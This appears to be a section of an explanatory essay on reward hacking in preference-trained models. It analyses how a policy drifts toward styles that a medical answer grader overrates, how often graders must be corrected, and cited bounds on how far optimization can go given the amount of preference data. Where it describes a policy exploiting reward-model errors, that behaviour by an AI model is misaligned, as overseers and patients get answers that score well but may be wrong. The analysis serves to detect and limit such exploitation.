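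This error should not last, however. If the policy now writes everything in the overrated style, the next 400 verdicts will all be about that style, so the standard error will fall to 3.4 points and the company will almost certainly see the problem. After the company corrects the grader, the policy will move to the next most overrated style, with an average error of about 21 points, and then to one with an error of about 17. Each round leaves less to exploit if the grader also keeps learning from the old verdicts. If it learns only from the latest batch, old errors can return. This fits Wolf and colleagues' finding that it is best to keep all the labels.

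The company also needs to know whether a retrained grader is better than the old one. Accuracy on held-out labels is the usual check, but an unreliable one. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels randomly reversed. They used each model in turn as the gold standard for the other nine. More accurate reward models generally produced better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. Comparing more answers to each prompt made the accuracy check more informative, even with the same annotation budget.

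If experts disagree about the target, new labels may keep pulling the policy in different directions. Suppose a third of physicians rank answer styles in the order brief, balanced, thorough. Another third rank them balanced, thorough, brief, and the rest thorough, brief, balanced. Two thirds of physicians then prefer brief answers to balanced ones, balanced to thorough, and thorough to brief. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that repeated training on such preferences can make a policy cycle indefinitely if each round stays close only to the latest model. Anchoring each round to a fixed reference model can stabilize training, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement about which style is best.

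### How much optimization the labels support

A company can also leave less room for undetected errors by optimizing less between corrections. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, a paper from September 2026, study how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. They treat training as choosing among many possible answers whose gold scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain in gold score is at most

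σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The limit from K applies because a policy that has hardly moved can't have improved much. The limit from M arises because the labels cover few answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest. On average, no more than 2pM of the answers they cover are relevant to a given prompt. Even someone who knew the exact gold scores of those answers could gain only about σ√(2 log(2pM)) by choosing the best one.

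K should therefore grow only as fast as the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by about 2.3. Raising K further does not increase the possible gain, but it does increase the risk of exploiting the reward model's errors. More data also brings diminishing returns. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons would raise the limit on the gain by only about 14%.

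Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on M comparisons, where M ranged from 600 to 300,000. They measured the highest gold score each proxy reached when choosing among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80% for one based on √M. But a curve based on log M also explained 99%, so the results are stronger evidence that the gain grows slowly with M than they are for the exact formula.

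The pattern persisted when the labels were noisy. The √(log M) curve still explained about 95% of the variation when 33.6% of the labels differed from those a perfectly consistent rater would have given. Two raters that noisy could disagree on as many as 45% of pairs, about twice the rate in HealthBench. According to the theory, noisy labels may require more comparisons before the same pattern appears.

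This supports the optimistic view, because random disagreement evidently doesn't prevent preference data from being useful. But the noise was centered on the gold model's scores, so the test does not cover mistakes that raters share. The comparisons also came from the starting policy and did not change as the policy improved. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive data collection and tests with human preferences to future work. Their limit therefore applies to a single round and does not show how much a company could gain by collecting new labels after each round.

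### When correction can keep up

For an average gap that raters can recognize, the company can estimate in advance how far the proxy might drift. The drift will usually stay below the floor plus one more round of drift, which is about 16 points with a 13.4-point floor and 3 points of drift per round. To keep the drift within 10 points, the company has to lower the floor to 7, which takes about 1,470 verdicts per checkpoint instead of 400. It could also train for fewer steps between checks, but would then have to pay for more checks.

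Correction is most likely to work when harm grows gradually with the average gap and the physicians' mistakes are mostly random. The grader must also be flexible enough to learn from the new verdicts without forgetting the old ones, and the company must be willing to return to an earlier checkpoint. Correction is likely to work on excessive length, for example, because physicians can easily notice it and an answer that is somewhat too long rarely does serious harm before the next correction.

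The optimistic argument fails if a single undetected error could be intolerable, if physicians all miss the same fault, or if the policy changes too much between checks. For fatal doses and invented references, the company needs targeted searches and independent fact-checking, and it should not release the model just because spot checks have found no significant drift.
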